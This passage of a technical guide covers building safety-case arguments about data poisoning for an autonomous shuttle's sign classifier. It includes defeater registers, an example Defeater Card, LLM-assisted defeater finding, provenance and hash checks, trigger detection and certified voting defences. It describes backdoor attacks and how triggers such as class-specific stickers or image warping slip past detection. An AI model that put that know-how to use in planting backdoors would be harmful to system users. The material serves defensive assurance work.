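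There is limited evidence that separating the confidence argument from the safety argument helps. Hawkins and colleagues report that, in their preliminary experience, it made arguments clearer and the core safety argument smaller. They give no measurements, and the safety case as a whole may not be any smaller.

Separate confidence arguments can also become a formality when authors attach the same paragraph about qualified staff and approved procedures to every link. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) identifies weaknesses in current practice that include confirmation bias, assurance done after the fact and safety cases treated as a "paperwork exercise". He argues that a better process would help more than new notations and tools. A claim point will therefore achieve little if the author fills it in only after deciding that the certificate is good enough.

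The shuttle company can avoid much of this by writing full confidence arguments only for links whose failure could leave a serious hazard uncontrolled. A few sentences and a reference to the deficit table may be enough for each. The company should also write down what the certificate needs to show before the assessment begins, so that the result cannot influence the standard. If someone could paste the finished text unchanged into another company's safety case, it probably contains nothing specific about this evidence.

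### Putting the doubts in a single argument

The alternative is to keep one argument and record each doubt beside the claim it affects. Bloomfield and colleagues record doubts as defeaters, adding claims and evidence to the argument as they address each one. They use a side claim to explain how the doubts affect confidence in the main claim. They describe calculating that confidence as a research topic, and in many situations they expect the argument's author to judge qualitatively that the doubts are no longer significant.

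Their template shows the advantage of this approach. It lists "datasets have been poisoned" among the defeaters for the adequacy of a dataset, so anyone following that part of the argument will encounter the possibility. But the same document also summarizes defeaters for machine-learning components, with possible mitigations, in an 18-row table that doesn't mention poisoning, so a developer who worked only from the table would miss it.

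Authors can use the same notation for both approaches. Version 3 of SCSC's Goal Structuring Notation standard introduced claim points and a way to record challenges within an argument.

A single argument suits a small safety case, an early draft or a doubt about one step. The author can change the claim and the doubt together, and a reader sees both at once. Separate arguments work better in a large safety case, especially when different teams write about the system and about its evidence, or when the same certificate supports several claims. The company can then assess the certificate in one place and refer to that assessment wherever it uses the certificate.

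A single argument would be enough for the shuttle's data argument alone, which has two supporting claims and one certificate. If the company separates the safety and confidence arguments for the whole vehicle, it should still keep the undeveloped poisoning claim in the main safety argument, so that readers who skip the confidence argument will see it.

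## Recording assumptions and defeaters about adversarial data

The undeveloped poisoning claim in the shuttle's revised argument shows that support is missing, but not which doubts the company must settle to provide it. A register of assumptions and defeaters restates each assurance deficit as a specific challenge to a specific part of the argument and assigns someone to answer it.

### Three kinds of defeater

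A defeater can challenge a claim, the evidence for it, or the step from one to the other:

- **Rebutting:** a reason to think the claim is false. "Unless someone put stickers on 250 stop-sign images and relabelled them" challenges the poisoning claim in this way.
- **Undercutting:** a reason why the evidence, even if accurate, does not establish the claim. "Unless poisoned images would also pass the label check" challenges the use of the certificate against poisoning.
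- **Undermining:** a reason to think the evidence itself is unreliable. "But someone altered the assessor's results before the certifier saw them" is an example.

One way to tell undermining defeaters from undercutting ones is to suppose that the evidence is completely accurate. The worry that results were altered, an undermining defeater, would then disappear. The undercutting defeater would remain, because poisoned images would still pass the label check.

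The kind of defeater also suggests how to respond. For an undermining defeater, the company may only need to repeat the assessment under better conditions. An undercutting defeater calls for different evidence or a narrower claim, because repeating the assessment would not address it. If a rebutting defeater turns out to be true, the company has to fix the data or the system.

### From philosophy to safety cases

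The philosopher John Pollock studied defeasible reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion. In 1987 he distinguished rebutting from undercutting defeaters. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013), in *Eliminative Induction*, added undermining defeaters and applied all three kinds to assurance cases. Their example is the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. Tweety might be a penguin (rebutting) or a bat (undermining). Tweety might also be a young bird of a species that flies, in which case the premise is true but the conclusion is uncertain (undercutting). *Eliminative Induction* begins rebutting and undercutting defeaters with "Unless" and undermining ones with "But", as the examples above do.

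Their method, eliminative argumentation, builds confidence in a claim by removing reasons to doubt it. In an example about a medical device, they list six doubts about whether the keypad markings are clear and eliminate four. They write the result as 4|6, read as "four out of six", which is a count and not a probability. The two remaining doubts are whether the test users were typical and whether the conditions of use were typical.

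In this method, a good test result counts as evidence only once the author says which doubt it removes. That suits the shuttle's certificate, which removes doubts about label accuracy but hardly any about poisoning. The method's weakness is that it counts all doubts equally. If the company eliminated nine doubts about labelling and left one about a backdoor, its score would be 9|10. Goodenough and colleagues care more about how many doubts remain than about the total, but the number remaining does not show how serious they are. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defines confidence as "absence of doubt", but an author may also have no doubts because they did not look for any.

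The method in Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), includes a systematic search for defeaters but still relies mainly on positive arguments. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (2024), Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby call a defeater that nobody has investigated a "doubt". An investigation may refute the defeater by showing it is false. If the investigation sustains it, the developer must change the argument or the system, or openly accept the flaw as a residual risk.

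Under their rules, a claim can be true, false or unsupported. An unanswered defeater makes the claim it challenges unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it. Even a doubt as vague as "I think there is something wrong here" has this effect, so one reviewer's hunch can leave an entire safety case unsupported. The argument is then unfinished, but the system is not necessarily unsafe. Goal Structuring Notation is less strict and leaves the effect of a challenge to expert judgement.

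Assurance 2.0 also separates what the evidence measures from the useful conclusion that the author draws from it. For the shuttle, the measurement is that 5 of 1,000 labels were wrong. To judge whether evidence E supports a useful claim C, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby suggest a measure such as:

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

A result near zero leaves the claim unsupported. The result is about 0.01 with the pass probabilities calculated earlier for clean data and for the 250-image attack.

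The company could also use an eliminative argument for the poisoning claim itself. It would start from the opposite claim, "someone has manipulated the training data in a way that makes the system hazardous", and try to refute every way that could have happened. This is demanding because an attacker needs only one route, and the company would also have to argue that its list of routes is complete. But it is hard to show directly that no attack occurred, so the list is useful even if the company cannot eliminate every route.

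### Assumptions and unstated doubts

An assumption is a claim that the author treats as true without arguing for it. Every argument needs some assumptions. For example, the shuttle company might reasonably assume that nobody can forge the hashes that identify its files.

Under the Assurance 2.0 rules, a claim with nothing beneath it is unsupported unless the author designates it as an assumption and justifies it, in which case it counts as true. The way the company records a gap in its knowledge can therefore determine whether its argument goes through. If it writes "the suppliers' annotators are honest" as an assumption, the argument above it can go through, but if it knows just as little and instead writes "unless an annotator planted poisoned images" as a defeater, the argument stops until someone answers the defeater.

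An assumption that nobody has checked is therefore an unstated doubt. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, notes that engineers often deal with defeaters only implicitly, since all safety engineers question their own arguments. A reviewer cannot tell from the finished text whether they questioned this particular argument.

A supplier's or annotator's good track record is weak support for assuming they are honest, because a dishonest one also has good reason to keep a clean record. It helps to rewrite each assumption as a defeater beginning with "Unless" or "But", and then ask who could answer it and with what evidence.

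### Adversarial data in the 2025 taxonomy

Gohar and colleagues based their taxonomy of defeaters on the six safety arguments they had collected. Two of them coded the defeaters independently, then the team merged overlapping codes into seven categories:

- **Logical fallacies:** errors in the reasoning.
- **Contextual:** faults, human errors, wrong settings, failed monitoring or unexpected conditions of use.
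- **Evidence validity:** incomplete, biased or unreliable evidence.
- **Requirements engineering:** missing, incorrect, ambiguous, outdated or inconsistent requirements.
- **Structural:** weaknesses in the design, such as having no backup.
- **Adversarial:** deliberate actions that compromise the system.
- **Uncertainty:** gaps in knowledge, randomness and unforeseen problems.

Data poisoning belongs in the adversarial category, whose only subtype is malicious intent. The example given is someone jamming a drone's communications. Gohar and colleagues also point out that a claim to have verified a system's configuration may not account for deliberate sabotage, which is close to the problem with the shuttle's certificate.

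Poisoning also overlaps with evidence validity, the category where the taxonomy places gaps in a machine-learning model's training data. If an attacker has poisoned the shuttle's test images, for example, the test results are invalid evidence with a malicious cause. Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap. The company should file such a defeater under both categories so that a security specialist who looks only at the adversarial entries doesn't miss it.

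The taxonomy is more useful as a reminder to consider attackers than as a guide to what they might do. It refers readers to specialised taxonomies for details of attacks on machine learning and computer vision. Its categories mostly describe where a problem comes from, so they don't replace the three kinds of defeater, which identify the part of the argument being challenged. An attacker can cause all three kinds.

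### The fields of a Defeater Card

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, offer a template for documenting a single defeater. They reviewed 46 papers, drew up 16 criteria for good documentation and arranged the fields around six questions:

- **Metadata:** an identifier, a tag, the type of defeater, the version, the date and the status. Their example statuses are open, mitigated and residual.
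- **What:** the claim or evidence affected, a description of the defeater and how someone found it.
- **Why:** the rationale, the underlying assumptions, and the severity or potential impact.
- **Who:** the automated tools involved, and the expertise of the people who took part. To protect privacy, the guidance is to record professional backgrounds and leave out personal details.
- **When:** the event that activates the defeater, its frequency and the phase of the system's life.
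- **Where:** the component affected and the operating conditions.
- **How:** monitoring and mitigation, the reliability and validity of the mitigation, its limitations and any residual risks.
- **Additional comments:** anything else.

Some fields need care when the defeater involves an attacker. In the example card for a drone's collision-avoidance system, the problem appeared in 15 of 100 test missions. Poisoning has no comparable rate because an attacker decides when to act, so the accurate entry for its frequency is usually "unknown". "Event/Trigger" is also confusing on a card about a backdoor, because it means the event that makes the doubt relevant, not the sticker that activates the backdoor.

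The template has no field for the person who must answer the defeater, since "Who" covers those who found or reviewed it. It also has no separate field for the conditions for re-evaluation, which the criteria include. The company can put both in the comments.

The cards have had little independent testing. Their creators completed two example cards, one for the drone and one for a molecular program (a set of reactions between DNA strands), and published 12 more, but left user studies for later. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which people leave out, misclassify or select defeaters to make a safety case look stronger, and the template cannot prevent this.

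Writing a full card for every doubt would be a lot of work, so the shuttle company could list every doubt in a register and write cards only for those that could change the decision to operate.

### Using language models to find defeaters

*CoDefeater* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 could find defeaters that human analysts had already identified. The analysts had found 103 defeaters for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from damage by its own particle beams, and 20 for a drone's battery. The researchers gave the model one claim at a time, with no examples and no further information about the system.

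In both sets, the model fully identified more than half of the defeaters, partly identified more than a third, and missed fewer than 15%. It also suggested five new defeaters for the battery that the researchers considered feasible, including one in which the drone has to keep dodging interference such as attacking birds. Other suggestions were redundant or far-fetched.

GPT-3.5 tended to miss defeaters that challenged an implicit assumption. One of the CERN claims described what happens when the system loses a 10 MHz signal. The analysts had asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, but the model did not. This weakness matters for poisoning because nothing in the sentence "at least 99% of labels are correct" prompts a reader to ask whether an attacker chose which labels are wrong. But GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so its misses are a poor guide to what current models would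 overlook.

Experts do not always agree on which generated defeaters are good. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, examined ratings of 171 AI-generated defeaters for the CERN system and a car's adaptive cruise control. Two safety experts had scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on what the flaw was, where it was and why it mattered. Their agreement ranged from −0.02 to 0.44 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

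The lowest figure, from the "why" scores for the cruise control, is less serious than it looks. The experts agreed on 42 of 75 defeaters, but each gave a score of 0 only once, so they mostly disagreed about whether a reason was specific or generic, and rarely about whether there was one. Rohlinger and colleagues also built an automatic rater, which they trained on defeaters that the two experts had rated alike. Its average F1 score of 0.84 out of 1 against the human ratings shows that it can imitate those experts, but does not show that it can recognise the most important doubts.

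Neither study was about data poisoning. The shuttle company could still use a model to add to its list, especially if it gives the model the assumptions and asks how an attacker could make each one false. Someone who knows the data would then have to decide which suggestions to keep.

### A register for the shuttle

The company can adapt the register below, in which the roles and statuses are invented. Unchecked assumptions and unanswered defeaters both have the status "open". "Kind if false" is the kind of defeater that an assumption would become if it were false.

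| No. | Assumption | Kind if false | Evidence that would answer it | Owner | Status | Reopen when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Nobody at the suppliers, including the annotators, set out to manipulate the images | Rebutting | Records of who handled and labelled each image; independent labelling by several people; a search designed to find poisoning | Purchasing manager | Open | A supplier changes its staff or subcontractors, or someone finds a suspicious image |
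| A2 | Nobody changed the files between acceptance and training | Undermining | Hashes of the files the training program read, matched with those taken at acceptance | Data manager | Open | The company starts another training run |
| A3 | An attacker controls at most 500 images | Undercutting | Upload and labelling limits for each person, with logs showing that they held | Security lead | Open | A limit changes, or one person turns out to have several accounts |
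| A4 | The test data is outside the attacker's reach | Undermining | Records showing separate collection, labelling and storage | Test lead | Open; D3 contradicts it | The test data changes, or someone new gains access |
| A5 | The pretrained network is clean | Rebutting | The original developer's training records; backdoor tests; replacement with a network of known history | Machine-learning lead | Open | The company changes the network, or someone reports a problem with it |

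| No. | Defeater | Kind | Evidence that would answer it | Owner | Status | Reopen when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Unless the quality measures would read the same with 250 poisoned images | Undercutting | A check that clean data would pass and poisoned data would usually fail | Safety-case author | Mitigated: the company no longer cites the certificate for the poisoning claim | Someone cites it for that claim again |
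| D2 | Unless an outsider sent poisoned images to the supplier that takes open contributions | Rebutting | Contributor records and a targeted search; or proof that the company removed those images | Purchasing manager | Open | Any supplier starts taking open contributions or changes its rules |
| D3 | But the test images share the source of the training images | Undermining | Results on images that the company has collected and labelled itself | Test lead | Open | The company adds test images from a training supplier |
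| D4 | But nobody ever secured the labelling tool, so its records may be false | Undermining | A comparison with label records kept outside the tool; a review of past access | Security lead | Open | The software changes, or someone discovers a break-in |
| D5 | But the certificate predates the current version of the dataset | Undermining | Matching hashes, or an assessment of every new or changed file | Data manager | Mitigated: the stored files match the certified hashes | The 40,000 new images arrive next spring |

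D3 contradicts A4, and the company cannot rely on an assumption it knows to be false, so it has to collect new test data or stop citing the test results as evidence against poisoning. A related doubt is that ordinary test images do not contain the trigger. This doubt is undercutting because it would remain even if every test label were correct, so it needs a separate row.

D5 and A2 both rely on hashes but cover different stages. The stored images may match the certificate even if someone altered the copies that the training program read. The keypad example from Goodenough and colleagues includes a defeater equivalent to D5, "the reviewed design is not the current design", and they also class it as undermining.

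Securing the labelling tool now would protect only future labels. To answer D4 for the labels already in the dataset, the company needs evidence about the period when the tool was open.

The company must justify the figure of 500 in A3, for example by citing the most images that one contributor can upload. The figure can support an argument that the system tolerates attacks up to that size, but it does not help to plan a search, because an attacker who controls 500 images may poison only 50, which are harder to find. To plan a search, the company has to state the smallest attack it wants to detect.

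A5 is wider than the poisoning claim, because someone could plant a backdoor by editing the network's weights without touching any training data. The company should therefore add a separate claim that nobody has tampered with the weights.

The owner of an entry gathers the evidence, but someone else should agree to close the entry. A purchasing manager who chose a supplier, for example, may find it hard to judge that supplier impartially. The company should also restrict access to the register, because an attacker could use it to find unresolved weaknesses.

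### A completed card

This is a full card for D1, the defeater that applies whenever a developer cites a data-quality certificate against poisoning:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Metadata** | |
| Defeater ID | SHUTTLE-D1 |
| Tag | Data poisoning; data-quality certificate |
| Type | Adversarial; evidence validity (undercutting) |
| Version | 2.0 |
| Date | 1 December 2026 |
| Status | Mitigated |
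| **What** | |
| Affected claim or evidence | The link from the certificate to "training data integrity is assured", in the first version of the safety case |
| Description | The quality measures would give almost the same results if 250 of the 500,000 images were poisoned |
| Source | An internal review that compared the data-quality clause with the poisoning claim |
| **Why** | |
| Rationale | Clean data would pass the label check 98.6% of the time, and data with 250 added false labels 97.5% of the time |
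| Underlying assumptions | The assessor drew 1,000 images at random and judged them correctly; annotators ordinarily mislabel 0.5% of images |
| Severity or potential impact | High. A backdoor could make the shuttle drive through a junction without stopping. Likelihood unknown |
| **Who** | |
| Automated | None |
| Human | A safety engineer raised the defeater; a statistician and a machine-learning security specialist reviewed it |
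| **When** | |
| Event or trigger | Someone cites the certificate as evidence against poisoning |
| Frequency | Once, in the first version of the safety case. The frequency of attacks is unknown |
| Phase | Writing the safety case, and every later revision |
| **Where** | |
| System or component | The traffic-sign classifier and its 500,000 training images. The card does not cover the pretrained network |
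| Operational context | Junctions where the shuttle relies on the classifier to recognise a stop sign |
| **How** | |
| Monitoring and mitigation | The company cites the certificate only for the quality claim and marks the poisoning claim as undeveloped. The author checks every revision for new uses of the certificate |
| Reliability and validity | A second reviewer confirmed that no claim about poisoning still depends on the certificate |
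| Limitations | This corrects the argument but does nothing to the images |
| Residual risks | The images may be poisoned, and nobody has searched them. See A1 and D2 to D4 |
| **Additional comments** | Owner: safety-case author. Reopen if anyone cites the certificate against poisoning again |

The status on this card could mislead someone who reads only the metadata. The company dealt with D1 by withdrawing a bad reason to believe the poisoning claim, but it has not replaced that reason with a sound one. Even if every defeater in the register is closed, the claim remains unsupported until the company provides evidence for it.

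Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby suggest keeping resolved defeaters as commentary, because later readers may have the same doubts. They also quote a colleague's objection that an assurance argument is "a brief, not a debate". The company can satisfy both views by keeping closed cards in the register and out of the main argument.

### When to stop listing doubts

People can always think of another doubt. Goodenough and colleagues stop looking for doubts when a claim or defeater is so obvious that no further doubts are credible. Assurance 2.0 requires confidence that no overlooked doubt could change the judgement. Both standards depend on what people find credible, which is a weakness when an attacker may be more inventive than they are.

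The shuttle company can make the decision less subjective by listing every point at which someone could add or change data, from the first photograph to the training run, along with the pretrained network and the test set. Each point needs an entry in the register or a written reason for having none. After that, a new doubt is worth adding only if it would change the evidence the company seeks or the conditions in which the shuttle runs. If the planned search covers stickers of every colour, "Unless the sticker is blue" adds little, but "Unless the trigger is rain on the sign" belongs in the register because a search for stickers would not find it.

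Outsiders should help with the list. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that an AI model could not help people carry out cyberattacks. They recommend including challengers from outside the developer whose explicit goal is to find flaws. They prioritise defeaters by their effect on confidence in the main claim, their effect on the logic of the argument, the probability that they are true, and the effort needed to resolve them. By these criteria, the shuttle company might begin with A2, since recording hashes during training takes little effort and a mismatch would invalidate the rest of its data evidence.

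Barrett and colleagues also tried to calculate overall confidence, and found that a fragment with just seven components needed 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% for the whole. The shuttle company could not defend a figure like that for the honesty of an annotator it has never met. Such a calculation also gives authors a reason to leave out doubts, since each one lowers the total. Counting eliminated doubts instead rewards authors for adding easy ones. A reviewer should therefore not judge a register by its length or by a score.

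### Wording a residual doubt

Some defeaters will remain after the developer has done everything it reasonably can. Assurance 2.0 sorts the risks they pose into three levels. A significant risk exceeds the acceptable threshold on its own, so the developer has to remove or reduce it. Minor risks are acceptable individually but may exceed the threshold when combined, and negligible risks are acceptable even when combined.

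An attacker complicates this sorting, because one person can exploit several weaknesses at once. Someone who gets into the labelling tool (D4) could poison the training images and also relabel test images from the same source (D3) to hide the attack from testing. Each doubt might look minor when assessed separately, so the company should assess doubts together if the same person could exploit the weaknesses behind them.

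"The risk of data poisoning is considered low" is a poor way to word a residual doubt, since it gives no reason and nobody takes responsibility for it. "There is no evidence of poisoning" is worse if nobody has looked. If the company has fitted the shuttle with a map of stop signs, it could write:

> We do not know everyone who handled the images before delivery. A supplier's annotator could have planted a clean-label backdoor, and our checks would probably have missed it. The safety director accepted this doubt on 1 December 2026, for Route 1 only, because the shuttle stops at every stop sign on its stored map, whatever the classifier outputs. The map does not show temporary signs, so the shuttle does not run during roadworks. The acceptance ends if the route or map changes, or if anyone finds a manipulated image.

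A reviewer can check each sentence and disagree with it. The most important part is the reason for acceptance, which here depends on how the shuttle behaves when the classifier is wrong.

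## Choosing evidence that can support a claim about poisoning

No single kind of evidence can show that nobody has manipulated the training data. Each kind supports a narrower claim and addresses only some of the doubts in the register. The shuttle company therefore needs several kinds, chosen so that no single attacker or mistake can defeat them all.

### Provenance records, supplier vetting and access logs

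A full provenance record for a shuttle image would list the photographer, the annotator and everyone who edited the file, with dates. An access log would show who opened or changed the file on each system that held it. If these records are complete and an attacker could not have edited them, they support the claim that only certain people could have changed the image.

They can also limit the size of an attack. If no annotator labelled more than 400 stop signs, a dishonest annotator working alone could have mislabelled at most 400.

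The records do not show whether the people they name were honest, so a company also vets its suppliers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft standard for protecting leading AI laboratories against the most capable state-backed attackers. It compares outside data with hardware components, because both can carry attacks from further up the supply chain. Its supplier controls, which mainly concern hardware, include an inventory of suppliers, continuous assessment against a common baseline, and contracts that pass security requirements down to subcontractors.

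The shuttle company could use the same controls for images. Checking subcontractors is especially important because three separate suppliers might all send their labelling to the same firm. However, Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private companies can vet individual staff well enough against the attackers they have in mind.

Records are also useful after an attack. *UTrace* (2024) describes research on poisoning traceback, which tries to identify the source of an attack. If the company finds a backdoor, it can use records that link each image to a supplier and an annotator to decide which other images to examine.

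### Hashes and signatures

A digital signature ties a file's hash to whoever holds a secret key. If a supplier signs a list of hashes when it finishes labelling, the company can recompute the hashes before training and compare them. The comparison will reveal a change to a single pixel, or to a single label if the hashed file includes it. A match supports the claim that these are the files the supplier signed.

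A valid signature does not show that the files were free of poisoning when the supplier signed them. If an annotator added the 250 stickers beforehand, every poisoned image has a valid signature. Signing earlier can catch more tampering. If a camera signs each photograph as it takes it, checking the signature would expose a sticker that someone later pasted in on a computer, though not a real sticker on a real sign. Signatures are also reliable only if the signer keeps the key secure, since anyone who obtains it can sign altered images.

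The company should also check the files during training, because the training program may read copies of them. *SoK*, a survey of machine-learning governance (Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, 2021), notes that developers often support their claims by inspecting the finished model, and suggests also collecting evidence during training. For the shuttle, the training program could hash every file as it reads it and send the hash to a log that the data team cannot edit.

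### Security questions in dataset documentation

*Datasheets for Datasets*, a widely known documentation standard from 2021, asks a dataset's creators about its purpose, contents, collection and maintenance. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, proposes adding four questions:

- Does the dataset's purpose put it at increased risk of attack?
- Did anyone take measures against attacks while processing the data?
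- Is there a list of known successful attacks on the dataset and malicious accesses to it?
- Will the dataset receive security updates?

Appel also proposes a security section for model cards, the equivalent documents for trained models. It would cover the sources of the training data, any measures to clean that data, and the results of security tests. The shuttle company could ask the developer of its pretrained network for this information.

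A completed datasheet is evidence that the supplier made certain statements. Appel warns that the answers may be incomplete or false because the person filling it in may lack the necessary information. He also warns that public answers could help attackers. Existing documentation is often poor. Appel cites a study in which fewer than half of the models had a model card, and fewer than 20% of those cards had a completed section on risks and limitations.

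Nobody has yet tested whether the added questions make systems safer. They are most useful for obtaining other evidence. If a supplier answers that it took measures against attacks, the company can ask for the report.

### Searching for triggers and poisoned items

STRIP, the trigger-detection technique that EASA mentions, blends one image separately with many clean images and runs the model on each blend. If the image shows an ordinary stop sign, the model's answers vary because the other pictures obscure the sign. But if the image contains a trigger, the model may keep giving the attacker's chosen answer because the trigger is still visible in the blends.

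STRIP measures this variation as entropy. For each blend, the entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gives to each class. STRIP averages this over the blends and flags the image if the average is unusually low.

STRIP examines images, not the network, so the result depends on which images the company gives it. Ordinary test images have no yellow sticker, so STRIP would find nothing unusual in them even if the classifier had a backdoor. The company should also run STRIP on the training images, which include the attacker's 250. If the company sets the threshold to flag 1% of clean images, STRIP will flag about 5,000 of the 500,000 training images, and someone will have to look at them.

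An attacker who knows about STRIP can design a trigger to avoid it. Gao and colleagues, who introduced STRIP in 2019, acknowledged that it may miss a trigger that works on only one class. The shuttle's attacker could make such a trigger by also putting stickers on other kinds of sign and leaving their labels correct, so that the classifier learns to react to the sticker only on a stop sign. These extra images would pass any label check. Another attack, WaNet (Nguyen and Tran, 2021), uses a slight warping of the whole image as its trigger. Blending disrupts the warping, so poisoned images have about the same entropy as clean ones.

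A general problem with detection is that, according to *UTrace*, such defences rely on assumptions about the clean data or the attack. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, describe an "arms race" in which attackers get around each new defence, so even the latest defences offer no guarantees.

Thiergart and colleagues write that robust detection of adversarial content, which includes poisoning, "remains an open research problem", and that the best available measures are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries, meaning operations with the equivalent of 1,000 experts and budgets of up to $1 billion. This does not mean that a search would miss a crude attack by a single annotator. They still require new data to stay in an isolated staging area until it has been through automated detection and human review.

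If its search finds nothing, the company can claim that the data probably contains no trigger of the kinds the search usually detects. It then has to show which kinds those are.

### Planting known poison

In a resistance test, the company adds known poison to a copy of its dataset. It then checks whether its search finds the poison and whether a classifier trained on the copy acquires the backdoor the poison is meant to create. CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard has a clause on such tests.

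To estimate how often the search misses, the testers could list possible triggers, such as stickers of different colours, warping and painted marks, and pick 60 at random. They would plant each one in 250 images without telling the people who run the search. If the search finds all 60, the company can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 5% of the triggers on the list, because a search that missed 5% would find all 60 only about 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). The calculation counts triggers, not images, because a search that cannot detect a trigger is likely to miss all 250 images that contain it. The estimate does not cover triggers outside the list, which an attacker could use.

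*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), for example, measures the effect of poisoning on the model. It manipulates 10% of a preference dataset, which teaches a language model what kinds of answer people prefer, to make the model mention a chosen subject. At the more random of two settings, the attack using Starbucks as the subject succeeded 37.1% of the time against a single model and 2.97% of the time against a group of 20 models that voted on each word.

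That is good evidence about this attack at this poisoning rate. Other attacks may do better, and the experiments described earlier show that success can vary widely with the choice of poisoned items and with chance. The company should therefore repeat each test and report the worst result as well as the average. It must also keep the poisoned copy out of the real training data.

### Training with a proven bound

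Some training methods mathematically guarantee that an attacker who changed no more than a stated number of training items cannot have changed the model's answer to a given input. The guarantee does not depend on recognising the trigger, and the most general methods also cover clean-label attacks.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced one such method, which works by voting:

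1. A fixed rule, based only on an item's own content, assigns each training item to one of k groups.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each group.
3. Every model votes on each new input, and the class with the most votes wins.

An inserted item enters only one group, so it can affect only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winning class to the runner-up, which reduces the gap between them by two. The number of insertions that the answer is certain to withstand is therefore:

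r = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties.

To be sure of withstanding 250 inserted images, the shuttle's classifier needs a gap of more than 500 votes between the top two labels. Even if nearly all the models agree, that takes more than 500 of them, each trained on fewer than 1,000 of the 500,000 images. If 70% vote for "stop" and 10% for the runner-up, the gap is 60% of the votes, so the company needs 834 models, each trained on about 600 images.

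Altering an existing image counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, because the altered version may go to a different group. The shuttle's attacker altered 250 images, which counts as 500 changes. The gap would have to exceed 1,000, leaving each model with fewer than 500 images.

Models trained on so few images are less accurate. Levine and Feizi tested the method on 39,209 German traffic-sign images in 43 classes:

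| Number of models | Images per model | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood for at least half of the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | About 780 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| 100 | About 390 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Doubling the number of models weakened the guarantee, because each model had too little data to learn from and the votes scattered.

With 780 images per model, the shuttle company could train about 640 models. If its images were as easy to learn from as the German ones, the vote would be about 89% accurate. It would withstand around 250 insertions for half of the test images, but would not withstand 250 alterations for any of them. A classifier that gets one sign in nine wrong is unlikely to be acceptable, even with a guarantee against poisoning.

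The computation required may be less of an obstacle. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) made the individual networks narrower as their number grew. Training 16 of them took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for a single large network. However, classifying 50,000 images took 119 seconds instead of 15, and a moving shuttle must classify images quickly.

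### Better bounds

Later methods make better use of the same votes. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round in which every model chooses between the two leading classes, so models that first voted for other classes still affect the result. This raised the share of traffic-sign images with a correct and guaranteed answer by up to 3.5 percentage points. With extra training, the method improved on earlier ones by about 12 to 27 points across three datasets.

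Counting votes differently may bring little further improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that if its conjecture is true and the individual models learn as efficiently as possible from their data, partition voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence. The most promising improvement would then be models that can learn from fewer images.

Guarantees can be stronger when they cover a narrower range of attacks. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many false labels each model in an ensemble can withstand, instead of assuming that one is enough to change its vote. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, an ensemble of 10 models withstood 219 false labels for half of the correctly classified test images, while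 an ensemble of 1,000 withstood only 173. The result assumes that the attacker changes only labels, so it does not cover stickers or clean-label attacks, which alter the images. It is also exact only for idealised, infinitely wide networks.

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) covers attacks that combine altered training items with a trigger in the input. The developer sets limits on the number of altered items, the size of the changes to their images and labels, and the size of the trigger. The shuttle company would have to check that a visible yellow sticker fits within the trigger limit.

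Sosnin and colleagues avoid voting by analysing ordinary training. At each step, they calculate a range that contains every value the attacker could have given each of the model's weights. The ranges widen as training goes on, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that they can become too wide to be useful after only a few steps, especially when there are many classes. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) offers exact answers for ordinary training, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that an earlier exact method based on similar programming was practical only for a few hundred training items.

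All these guarantees have a condition that the company must support with other evidence. A guarantee that holds for up to 250 insertions is useful only if the company can show, for example from provenance records and upload limits, that an attacker could not have made more. Wang and Feizi add that the guarantee covers backdoors only if the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. If all 640 models start from the same pretrained network, a backdoor in that network could change every vote.

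### Voting by supplier

The company could also use partition voting more cheaply for the shuttle by training three models, each on one supplier's images. If all three agree that a sign is a stop sign, no single supplier can have changed the result, however many images it poisoned, because the other two models would outvote its own.

If the suppliers contributed equally, each model would have about 167,000 images, over four times as many as the whole German dataset. The loss of accuracy should therefore be much smaller than with hundreds of models. Wang and Feizi found that three narrower networks took about twice as long as one large network to classify the same images. Their paper also describes a related method that groups training data by collection time, which protects against attackers who start too late or do not continue for long enough.

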